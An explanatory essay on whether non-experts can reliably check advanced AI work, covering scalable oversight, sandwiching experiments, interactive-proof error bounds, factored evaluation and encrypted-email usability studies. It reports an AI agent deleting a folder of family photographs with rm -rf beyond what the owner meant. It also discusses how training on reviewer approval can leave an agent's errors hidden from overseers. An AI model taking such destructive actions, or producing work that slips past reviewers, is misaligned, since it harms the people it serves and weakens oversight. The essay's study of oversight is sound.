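# Can non-experts reliably check the work of advanced AI systems?

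## What a non-expert overseer is asked to do

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces or does, and correct, stop or reject it when it goes wrong. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on such a person as the final check. Increasingly, that person could not have done the work themselves and cannot judge it by reading it through. They are then a non-expert overseer, someone whose approval has consequences but who cannot tell without help whether to give it.

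In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer in many steps. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Davidov gave it permission to delete "temporary office files", and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. According to the agent's account, quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, its script had run rm -rf, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, bypassing the Trash, on a folder the agent took to be separate and empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the loss as alleged and adds that Apple's support staff helped recover the files.

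Landymore calls Davidov a developer, so he may well have known the command, but someone who has never opened a command line would not. Under Anthropic's current rules, that person must select "Allow" before the agent can permanently delete anything. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* also tells users that they shouldn't expect to validate every command and that they remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf.

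People need some training to tell whether a deletion command points at the right place, but they can check whether a folder is empty by opening it. How reliably non-experts can check such work depends a good deal on whether designers can show them the folder instead of the command.

### Three kinds of overseer

The most familiar kind of non-expert overseer is the user who approves an agent's actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents that stop to ask for permission make their users overseers as well. While trying to get something done, users also have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and the steps arrive faster than they can review them.

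Raters score or compare a language model's outputs before the public sees the model. Developers train the model partly on these judgements, which pushes it towards outputs that score well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment that illustrates this work. Paid participants took a short tutorial, then read sentences written by an AI system and marked how accurate each one was. Some also saw a box titled "Experimental AI-generated Factcheck", with a warning that it might mislead them. When raters work on real training data, their mistakes do no visible damage at the time, but they become part of what the model learns from.

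Officials and citizens are instead asked to accept a claim about a whole system, such as that a model is safe enough to deploy or that a voting machine counted correctly. A developer might one day support the first claim with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a published outline for a safety case based on technical controls over untrusted models, and reports that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case. Officials also use AI systems in their own work. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the EU's AI Act, human overseers of the systems it classes as high-risk are expected to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, avoid deferring too readily to the system's suggestions and override it where necessary. Most of these requirements have yet to take effect. The Slovenian regulator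 AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows the whole Act in effect in 2028.

Terms from computer science can describe all of these people. In an interactive proof, an idea from the 1980s, a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true, and the weaker party asks questions before deciding. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) treats the AI model as the powerful party and the human as the weaker one. Two more terms, comprehension and adherence, come from research on security warnings.

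| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | The party that makes and supports a claim | An agent reports that a folder is empty |
| Verifier | The weaker party that checks the claim | The user opens the folder to look |
| False acceptance | Accepting a wrong claim or a harmful action | The user allows the deletion of a folder full of photographs |
| False rejection | Rejecting a true claim or a harmless action | The user refuses to let the agent delete an empty folder |
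| Comprehension | Understanding what a check or warning means and why it matters | The user knows that the deleted files will not go to the Trash |
| Adherence | Taking the safe action that a check or warning recommends, with or without understanding it | The user presses "Cancel" because the dialog recommends it |

An oversight scheme is sound if it rarely accepts what it should reject, and complete if it rarely rejects what it should accept. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a user who refuses all of an agent's requests never approves a harmful one, but also gets no use out of the agent.

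### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

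In the first definition the overseer lacks time, and in the second the overseer lacks ability. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that time will matter more in practice, because people could eventually work out whether almost any single action was good, but agents take far too many actions for people to do this each time. The discussion below the essay gives the example of a code change. A reviewer can rate the change after studying the code base, the tests and the full record of what the agent did, but this is too much work to do for every change. This seems right for a reviewer who can program, but one who cannot would first have to learn, which makes the distinction between lacking time and lacking ability much less useful.

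It is hard to test an oversight method on work that nobody can judge, because there is no way to tell whether the method succeeded. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, and researchers then judge the results by the experts' standard. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers could. In another, people who speak only English or only French, with at most a dictionary for the other language, try to do the same for a translation model.

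Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with ten people, five for each of two tasks, who could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that run from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Alone, the participants got 57.2% of the exam questions and 48.6% of the story questions right. With the assistant, they got 75.4% and 76.8%. This was better than the assistant did by itself, which was about 66% and 67% with the best prompting the team tried, but well below the published estimates for experts, 90% and 93.5%.

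Two of the participants' methods for checking the assistant required no knowledge of the subject. For the stories, one participant found it most reliable to ask for a quotation that contained the answer and then look it up in the text. For the exams, participants asked about each answer choice separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

Participants were overconfident in the answers they were surest of. When the group's combined vote reached 99%, the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant sounded confident and they knew too little to object. They also had an easier job than a real overseer would, because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which of their methods worked. A real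 overseer can't count on that feedback. The study used answer keys in place of experts. The team also excluded from its results the one person in each group who did very well without help, which kept the participants non-expert but made it harder to notice cases where the assistant didn't help.

Newer work applies the design to software. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who can neither fully specify a program nor check it steers a model towards what they want, and an expert who took no part in the work judges how close the result came. The design still needs that expert, though Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods reliable enough to make the graders unnecessary. Models released since 2022 answer MMLU questions at about the estimated expert level on their own, so MMLU is no longer a suitable task for this design, and the same will happen to other tasks.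 According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, as of October 2026 there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### A sound scheme and a tired verifier

In the classical theory of interactive proofs, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly as prescribed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the algorithm with a person. In one example, a language model gives a conference organiser a schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker is free at a certain hour, and checks it against fixed records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a single random check exposes the fault with probability at least 1/J,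 whatever argument the model gives for the schedule. With 50 requirements that minimum is 2%, so the organiser has to make many checks.

All this assumes that the organiser chooses at random and reads the right row. People do neither very dependably after forty checks at the end of a working day. A scheme can be sound in theory if the verifier executes each check correctly, but it is an open question how well it works when the verifier is tired and does not understand the check. Zhang and colleagues include the chance of human error in their guarantee but take its size as given, and only experiments with people can measure it.

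One response is to help the person understand. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned the warning that Google's Chrome browser shows when a connection may be insecure. They aimed mainly for comprehension, with adherence as the fallback. Comprehension stayed low, but adherence rose from 37% to 62%. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, notes that a person can fully understand a warning and still not know what to do about it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow agents down at important moments, and employers to train and rotate overseers. They also argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight needs. If so, understanding becomes harder to maintain as people rely more on these systems.

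Chrome's result is a weak reason to settle for adherence without comprehension when people oversee agents. A browser shows a warning because software has already detected a possible problem, and the user has a recommendation to follow. When an agent asks to delete a folder, there may be no recommendation, or only the agent's own.

A different response is to design a check that works without understanding. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". The user decides based on their own checks, without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it reached its answer. The conference organiser and the reader who looks up a quotation both do this. The user still needs some understanding, though. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that a person who uses a tool to help with the checking must still operate it correctly, interpret what it shows and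 trust that its makers built it properly.

The remaining option is to hand the check to a machine or to other people. Cranor recommends keeping humans out of security decisions wherever feasible. Her example is anti-virus software, which once asked the user what to do about every virus it found and later began to quarantine infected files by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar change to the company's coding agent, where an automated check now replaces most requests for approval. The change followed a test in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. But someone has to decide whether to trust the new checker, and that can be as hard for a non-expert as the original decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

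### Some answers are hard to check

Non-experts can check work they don't understand only if the task allows such a check, which it often does. Solving a Sudoku takes search, but anyone who knows the rules can confirm in about a minute that a finished grid obeys them. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured a similar gap in web research, where a model called GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer to a hard question and about 18 to verify one. For some other tasks, checking takes nearly as much effort as solving, and it can take more. Computer code, for example, may be fairly simple to write but need a full audit to establish that it has no security holes.

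*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that questions with many right answers can also be easier to answer than to grade. For example, anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that differ in structure, but checking whether two large networks drawn by someone else differ in structure can take far more work.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from very difficult mathematics. Three AI models wrote solutions and then graded their own solutions step by step, with human annotators' judgments as the standard for correctness. On all but a few problems, each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The two shares would be equal for a model that marked every step as correct without reading any of them, so the result shows that the models checked better than that, but not that checking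 is easy.

Checkability is how easily a given person can tell a right output from a wrong one, and it depends on the person as much as on the task. A fluent French speaker can spot a mistranslation at a glance, while someone with a dictionary may need an hour and still miss it. Someone who cannot program can check that a new website's pages load and its buttons work, but not whether the site leaks its visitors' passwords.

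## How checking errors change the guarantee

In a standard example of an interactive proof, a person who cannot compare two large networks of dots and lines can still check a prover's claim that they differ in structure. In each round, the person secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renumbers its dots at random, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the renumbered copy could equally have come from either, so the prover has to guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2, ten rounds with probability 1/1,024 and twenty rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

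*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a benchmark that tests AI agents as provers. Its formal definitions require completeness only for an honest prover but soundness against every possible prover. This makes soundness attractive for overseeing AI, since the overseer doesn't have to trust the model.

The overseer has to carry out the procedure properly. Suppose the overseer renumbers only a few of the dots because renumbering all of them is tedious. A prover can then recognise each network by the numbers that didn't change, answer correctly every time and convince the overseer that two identical networks differ. The overseer might also write down the coin toss wrongly and reject an honest prover's correct answer.

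### The error formula

Zhang and colleagues account for such mistakes with two numbers. The first, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. In the network example, q is 1/2. The second, c, is a lower limit on the person's execution reliability, the probability that they carry out the check correctly.

A check is certain to catch a false claim only when two things happen together: the person executes it correctly, and the correctly executed check exposes the fault. The probability of both is at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

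1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.55. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always lets the false claim through. Some botched checks would reject the claim by luck, but the guarantee has to hold even when none do.

The verifier starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each passed check, divides it by the bound for that round. With a bound of 0.55, each pass multiplies the value by about 1.82. The verifier rejects after a single failed check and accepts once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest probability of false acceptance the verifier will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20, which takes six passes with a bound of 0.55, compared with five for a verifier who never makes mistakes.

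A gambling example shows why the verifier waits for the evidence value to reach 1/δ. Suppose the claim is false and the evidence value is a gambler's money. In each round, the gambler has at most a 55% chance of winning. A win multiplies the money by 1/0.55, and a loss takes all of it, so the money cannot grow on average. A gambler who starts with £1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching £20, because a higher chance would push the average above £1. This holds for any strategy the prover uses and whenever the verifier decides to stop. The rounds don't have to be independent, but the 55% limit must hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones.

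The probability that a claim with an evidence value of 20 is true depends on how common true claims are, so it can be well below 95%. Suppose a reviewer accepts 5% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and that only 20 claims in every 1,000 are true. The reviewer will accept 49 false claims and 18 true ones, so about 27% of the accepted claims will be true.

A true claim must also pass every round. In each round, the model must give an adequate response, such as citing the right record, and the person must carry out the check correctly. If the model responds adequately with probability at least a, the claim survives the round with probability at least a × c, and multiplying these figures across all rounds gives the guarantee for the whole review. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The target for false acceptance therefore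 sets a minimum length for the review, and the target for false rejection sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no review length can meet both targets.

### A schedule with 20 requirements

The conference example from the previous section shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks exactly one requirement, each check finds it with probability 1/20, so q is 0.95. The table shows how many passed checks the organiser needs to keep false acceptance to 5%, assuming the model always cites the right records.

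| Execution reliability (c) | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed probability of accepting a true schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 59 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.1% |

An organiser who gets one check in ten wrong needs only seven more checks than a perfect one to guard equally well against false schedules. But the guarantee for true schedules almost disappears, because the chance of getting all 66 checks right is 0.9^66, or about 0.001.

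The 0.1% is a worst case, in which every mistake leads the organiser to reject. Someone who skims through times is probably more likely to overlook a clash than to imagine one. If all the organiser's mistakes were overlooked clashes, a true schedule would always pass, and the 5% limit on false acceptance would still hold. But a designer has to know which kind of mistake people make before relying on this.

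Allowing a second look after a failed check also helps a great deal, and it adds very little work. Under the protocol, one failed check is final, but most organisers who found a clash would look again. Suppose they reject only if the second look fails too, and that mistakes on the two looks are independent. With c = 0.9, they now need 73 rounds to keep false acceptance to 5%, and the guaranteed probability of accepting a true schedule rises from 0.1% to 48%, which is still poor.

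Drawing at random is a bad method for a list this short, since a perfect organiser could settle the matter by reading all 20 requirements once. An organiser with c = 0.9 who did the same would miss a single conflict with probability up to 10% and pass a true schedule with probability at least 12%. Zhang and colleagues give a larger example with 100 requirements, where an organiser with c = 0.9 needs 332 passed random checks. If the organiser uses only a fifth of the rounds for random draws and the rest to follow up whatever looks suspicious in the conversation, the number of rounds needed rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well be better than random ones, but they don't count towards the guarantee because nobody can say in advance how often they would expose a conflict.

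### Five small checks or one large one

Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error, as in Zhang and colleagues' other example. An AI model multiplies two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and gives C as their product. Each entry of the product is found by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding up the results. For 20-by-20 matrices, the whole product takes 15,600 multiplications and additions.

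The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut in 1977. The verifier tosses a coin for each of the 20 columns of C and adds up the columns whose coins landed heads, which gives one column of 20 numbers. The verifier then adds up the same columns of B and multiplies A by the result. If C is right, this gives the same column, so if the two columns differ, C is wrong.

Suppose C has one wrong entry, in its seventh column. The two results differ exactly when the seventh coin lands heads, so the check catches the error half the time. If C has several wrong entries, the errors in a row can cancel out when the verifier adds the columns. But if they cancel when the seventh coin lands tails, changing only that coin to heads adds one more error to the sum, so they no longer cancel. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, wherever the errors are.

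Zhang and colleagues require at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance, and compare five of these checks with one direct multiplication. Direct multiplication is exact, so its q is 0, but it demands more of the person checking. Zhang and colleagues express this demand as cognitive load, a number for how much a person has to read and keep in mind. They assign a load of 0.20 to the direct multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 to each small check, then repeat the calculation with the load for direct multiplication halved.

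| Check | Assumed load | False acceptance at most | True acceptance at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 0.010 to 0.014 each | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One direct multiplication, lower load | 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

With the original figures, only the five small checks meet both targets. Four would accept too many wrong products, and six would reject too many right ones. If we halve the assumed load of the direct multiplication, direct multiplication also meets both targets and accepts right products more often than the five checks do.

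The loads assigned to the small checks matter just as much. By Zhang and colleagues' count, five random checks take 11,700 operations, three quarters as many as direct multiplication, but their total assumed load is less than a third of that for direct multiplication. If load rose in proportion to the arithmetic, each small check would have a load of 0.03. Five checks would then guarantee only an 88.7% probability of accepting a correct product, and no other number of checks would meet both targets either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations does not establish how hard a check is for a person.

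In both designs the reviewer also has a tool that does exact arithmetic. A computer that can do 2,340 operations for one small check can do 15,600 almost as easily, so in practice the reviewer should let it multiply the matrices. The example proves that several weak checks can beat one exact check, but it is not evidence that they do so for any real person on any real task.

### Where the reliability figures come from

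The loads feed into a formula for execution reliability. One factor rises with effort and expertise, and another shrinks exponentially as the load grows, though more slowly for experts. The formula has sensible features. For example, a reviewer who splits a fixed amount of effort over more checks does each one less carefully. But Zhang and colleagues, who call the formula illustrative, chose its shape and numbers without measurements of people.

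Their simulations also had no human participants. They draw on *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), in which one language model defends an answer and another questions it, then accepts or rejects it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among the answers that Sonnet did not revise, Haiku accepted 67% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a useful sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones on the same exam.

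Sedoc and colleagues take Haiku's collapse as a sign that the verifier knew too little for any length of review to work. In their later paper, they offer this only as a possible explanation, and that caution seems right. The verifier model could ask any question and followed no prescribed check or threshold, so we can't tell from its results whether q was too high or c too low. The results are also weak evidence about people, who get tired in ways that a language model does not.

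The response figure a needs evidence too. In the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, the agent's claim is always true, and it only has to convince the verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 21 of the 40 multi-round tasks. Practical errors with the protocol or the tools occurred in 44% of its failed runs, and in eight tasks it failed despite having found the right method. These tasks are hard mathematical problems, much harder than looking up when a speaker is free. But even if a model cites the right record 99% of the time, its guaranteed probability of convincing a perfect organiser that a true schedule is correct is only 55% over 59 rounds.

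Zhang and colleagues propose measuring c with an experiment that gives three groups the same total time. One group would review a whole claim at once, another would check small pieces of evidence laid out in advance, and the third would request the same pieces from the model. This would show whether splitting up a review helps and whether talking to the model adds anything. But the experiment would only give an average, and the guarantee needs c to hold for every check a person might face, including when a model words its answers to make the check harder. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is also an average over one collection of commands.

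### Errors that repetition does not remove

A checker can be reliable on average and still miss the same error every time. Suppose one of the organiser's 20 requirements concerns a speaker who joins remotely, and the records list that speaker's hours in another time zone. The organiser doesn't know to convert them, so always gets this requirement wrong and the other 19 right, for an average reliability of 95%. With c = 0.95, the formula implies that 62 passed checks keep false acceptance to 5%. But if the schedule's only conflict involves the remote speaker, the organiser will always accept the schedule, however many checks they make.

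The formula is still correct, because c has to hold for each check and it is 0 for the remote speaker. The example shows the difference between random and systematic errors. Random errors are slips that a person might not make on a second attempt, so repeating the check reduces them. If an organiser overlooks a visible clash 10% of the time, they will miss it in both of two independent checks 1% of the time. Systematic errors recur whenever the same person, or anyone with the same gap in their knowledge, faces the same check. These are the bigger worry for non-experts, because lacking expertise largely means having such gaps.

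A second checker helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it to the patient. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that nurses did the required second check for between about half and almost all doses, depending on the study. Even a completed check may add little, they write, because the second nurse may simply confirm what the first one found, each may leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. A 2020 review they cite found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. This may be partly because few studies were rigorous, and many counted signatures without assessing whether the second nurse had checked independently. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues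 warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can also cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explores how to tolerate systematic errors. Random errors can be averaged out by asking a person the same question enough times, but getting around a systematic error requires asking different questions. The post assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. It then lets an opponent of the prover overturn any of the person's answers, up to that share. The prover wins only if the argument still holds whichever answers the opponent overturns.

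This protects against unknown weak spots, but only arguments with some redundancy can pass. In the organiser's schedule, an opponent who is allowed to overturn one answer in 20 can make any true schedule fail unless each requirement can be checked in a second way. A similar worry comes up in the discussion below the post, about hard questions whose answers depend on a few particular facts.

The error rate also depends on which questions count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but AI systems might steer the conversation towards that 1%. When a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers, one reply was that designers could use larger and more expert teams where possible, and otherwise raise ε until the scheme stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would make the scheme as cautious as it can be while remaining useful,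 though this may not be cautious enough.

A model may make errors that reviewers miss without trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and are rewarded in training for work that human reviewers approve of. Such training discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those they are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model recognize it is being tested, and reviewers may not think to look for them. If this is right, reviewers' measured reliability at catching ordinary human mistakes will overstate their reliability at catching the mistakes that a trained model leaves behind. Bowkis and colleagues argue this from how training works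 and do not measure the size of the effect.

They also apply the point to evidence from many sources. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each of which indicates that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are independent, they make a strong case together. If all ten rest on the same wrong assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one. In the evidence formula, ten independent checks that each pass a false claim with probability 1/2 would reduce the probability of false acceptance to 1/1,024. But if a false claim that passes the first check is certain to pass the other nine, the probability stays at 1/2. Zhang and colleagues' rule handles this correctly, because the bound for each round must account for earlier passes and the later passes here would add no evidence, but the person applying the rule would have to know about the shared assumption.

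### Judging one step at a time

The organiser could write down a complete list of requirements and easily compare two times, but most arguments are harder to divide into separate checks. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, William Saunders and colleagues describe an experiment that the research organisation Ought (2020) ran on arguments in ordinary prose. In their method, which they call factored evaluation, different people each judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest, and a fixed rule combines their judgements.

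An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and each step had at least four judges. The rule accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to hold, so one weak step was enough to reject it.

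The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method's results depended heavily on its settings, which specify how to combine several people's estimates of one step and how high the combined estimate must be. With the two-level arguments and the best settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. With another reasonable choice of settings, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

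Some of this was random error, as different judges gave very different estimates for the same step. But the estimates were also biased upward. For most steps the average was above 50%, even when the claim was false, and Ought notes that using the average as the verdict would have let through more false claims. Adding more judges would have reduced the random error in the average but not the bias.

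The splitting itself also caused errors. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence. In one argument, for example, the expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted "rich kids" and "brats" from the review. The full review made clear that the characters were older, and mentioned that one was a college graduate, but these clues were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. A judge could therefore assess the material on the screen correctly and still accept the step. Greater care would not have helped, because the problem was q in Zhang and colleagues' terms.

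These results come from an exploratory study and may not carry over to other kinds of argument. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited two-level arguments, which probably made the task easier. But the opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so nobody could point out directly that some evidence was missing. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in words and breaking arguments into smaller steps, but had not yet tried either.

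Smaller steps may not be enough when the hard part is judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to whether a new, more capable model is scheming. One can split a safety assessment into many such questions, but each still requires judgement, and experts may disagree. Existing proposals for scalable oversight generally assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far that is true of safety research. Testing it there will be harder than it was for Ought, which could always find out whether a claim was true by having someone read the whole review.

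## Encrypted email: a sound system its users could not operate

Since the 1990s, researchers have watched ordinary people try to use encrypted email. Because the mathematics behind it is sound, these studies come close to directly measuring execution reliability, the c in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

Public-key encryption gives each person two linked keys, which are long strings of data. Anyone can use Bob's public key to encrypt a message to him, but only his private key can decrypt it. Bob can also sign a message with his private key, and anyone who has his public key can confirm that he signed it and that nobody has changed it since. For this to work, Bob has to generate the two keys, give out the public one, and keep the private one secret and backed up. To write to Alice, he has to get her public key, make sure it is hers, and encrypt with it instead of his own.

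### Twelve people with 90 minutes each

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, an encryption program advertised as accessible to novices. They call security software usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. They also list five properties that make security harder to design for than, say, word processing.

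| Property | Why it makes security hard |
|---|---|
| Unmotivated user | People want to send email, not manage security, so they put off learning about it or assume it is working |
| Abstraction | Security often depends on abstract rules about who may access what, which come naturally to programmers but not to many other people |
| Lack of feedback | Software can't easily summarise whether a complicated set-up is safe, and it can't catch many errors because only the user knows what they want |
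| Barn door | Once a secret lies unprotected, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it |
| Weakest link | An attacker needs only one mistake, so users have to attend to every part |

All 12 participants had experience with email, and a few were programmers, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. They had the manuals, and a researcher posing as the colleagues answered their emails and told them when a message arrived unencrypted or unreadable. Real users would often get less help.

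| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep the secret out of unencrypted email | 3 of 12 sent it unencrypted |
| Work out how to encrypt at all | 1 of 12 never did |
| Encrypt with the right keys | 7 of the other 11 used only their own public key, and 1 made new keys for his colleagues himself |
| Give out their own public key | 2 of 12 never got that far, and 3 of the other 10 needed a prompt |
| Get the colleagues' public keys | 4 of 12 failed, and 5 of the other 8 had some prompting |
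| Decrypt a reply | 1 of the 5 who received one failed |
| Prepare a certificate for cancelling a lost key | None of the 3 who got this far completed it |
| Remember their pass phrase | 1 of 12 forgot it and had to make new keys |

By the end of the test, four of the 12 participants had signed and encrypted the message correctly. Twelve people are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Whitten and Tygar designed the test to find severe problems, not to measure how common they are.

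Using one's own key is a sensible mistake, because an ordinary key locks and unlocks the same door, and PGP's pictures of keys and padlocks didn't show that its keys work differently. The error is also systematic, so trying again doesn't help. One participant never seemed to understand what was wrong, even after hearing twice that his colleagues couldn't read his email. Only two of the seven recovered fully, both after fairly explicit hints.

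Only three of the eight participants who obtained their colleagues' keys wondered whether the keys were genuine. One of the three felt reassured because all the other keys were signed with the campaign manager's key. But the manager's key came from the same public server, where anyone could post a key under any name. An impostor could have posted fake keys for the whole team and signed them all with the fake manager's key.

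### The same mistakes, years later

Later versions of PGP did more of the work automatically. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, by Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, reports a pilot study of PGP 9 with six novices. All six could decrypt messages, because the program did it for them. None managed to encrypt or sign a message, or to verify a key. PGP 9 could encrypt in the background, but it did not show people writing a message whether that message would be encrypted. Automatic decryption also created a new weakness. When the researchers sent ordinary text made to look like a decrypted message, two of five participants could not tell which emails were legitimate.

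*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. Ten pairs of students tried to exchange tax information, and one pair succeeded. That pair took the full 45 minutes, and one of the two had already learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own key. Three pairs made a new key in the friend's name and encrypted with that. One participant typed the secret above the encrypted text, and another sent a friend his private key together with its password. One participant said that in real life they would have given up after five minutes and called.

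That participant's solution is good for a single secret. But the study shows that 16 years of better software had done little to help people who didn't know how the keys worked.

### Whose key is it?

Someone who uses the software correctly can still encrypt a message to the wrong person. Suppose an attacker, Mallory, gives Alice his own public key and labels it "Bob". He can then read each message Alice sends to Bob, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. In most messaging apps, the company's server hands out the keys, so anyone who controls the server could do this.

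Many apps let two people check that Mallory hasn't swapped a key. They can scan a code from each other's screens or compare fingerprints, which are long numbers that the app computes from their keys. If Mallory has swapped a key, the numbers will almost certainly differ. In the error formula, q is therefore close to 0, and the result depends almost entirely on c.

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) measured how well people did this in the messaging app Signal. They had 28 computer science students chat with "Bob", secretly swapped his key, and asked the students to verify his identity. Seven compared the keys correctly, so c was about 0.25. With q at 0, the formula allows up to 75% false acceptance. Thirteen students (46%) wrongly believed they had verified Bob, and the other eight knew they hadn't or were unsure. Six of the 13 thought that accepting his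 new key had verified him. Others met Bob in person or asked him questions, in one case whether he thought the chat was secure.

Students who compared the keys correctly did not always understand the result. Of the seven who found that the keys didn't match, only three suspected an attack, and three others thought the app was malfunctioning. Of the eight who knew they hadn't verified Bob, or were unsure whether they had, five suspected that somebody was intercepting the messages. Signal's message about the mismatch included no advice on what to do next.

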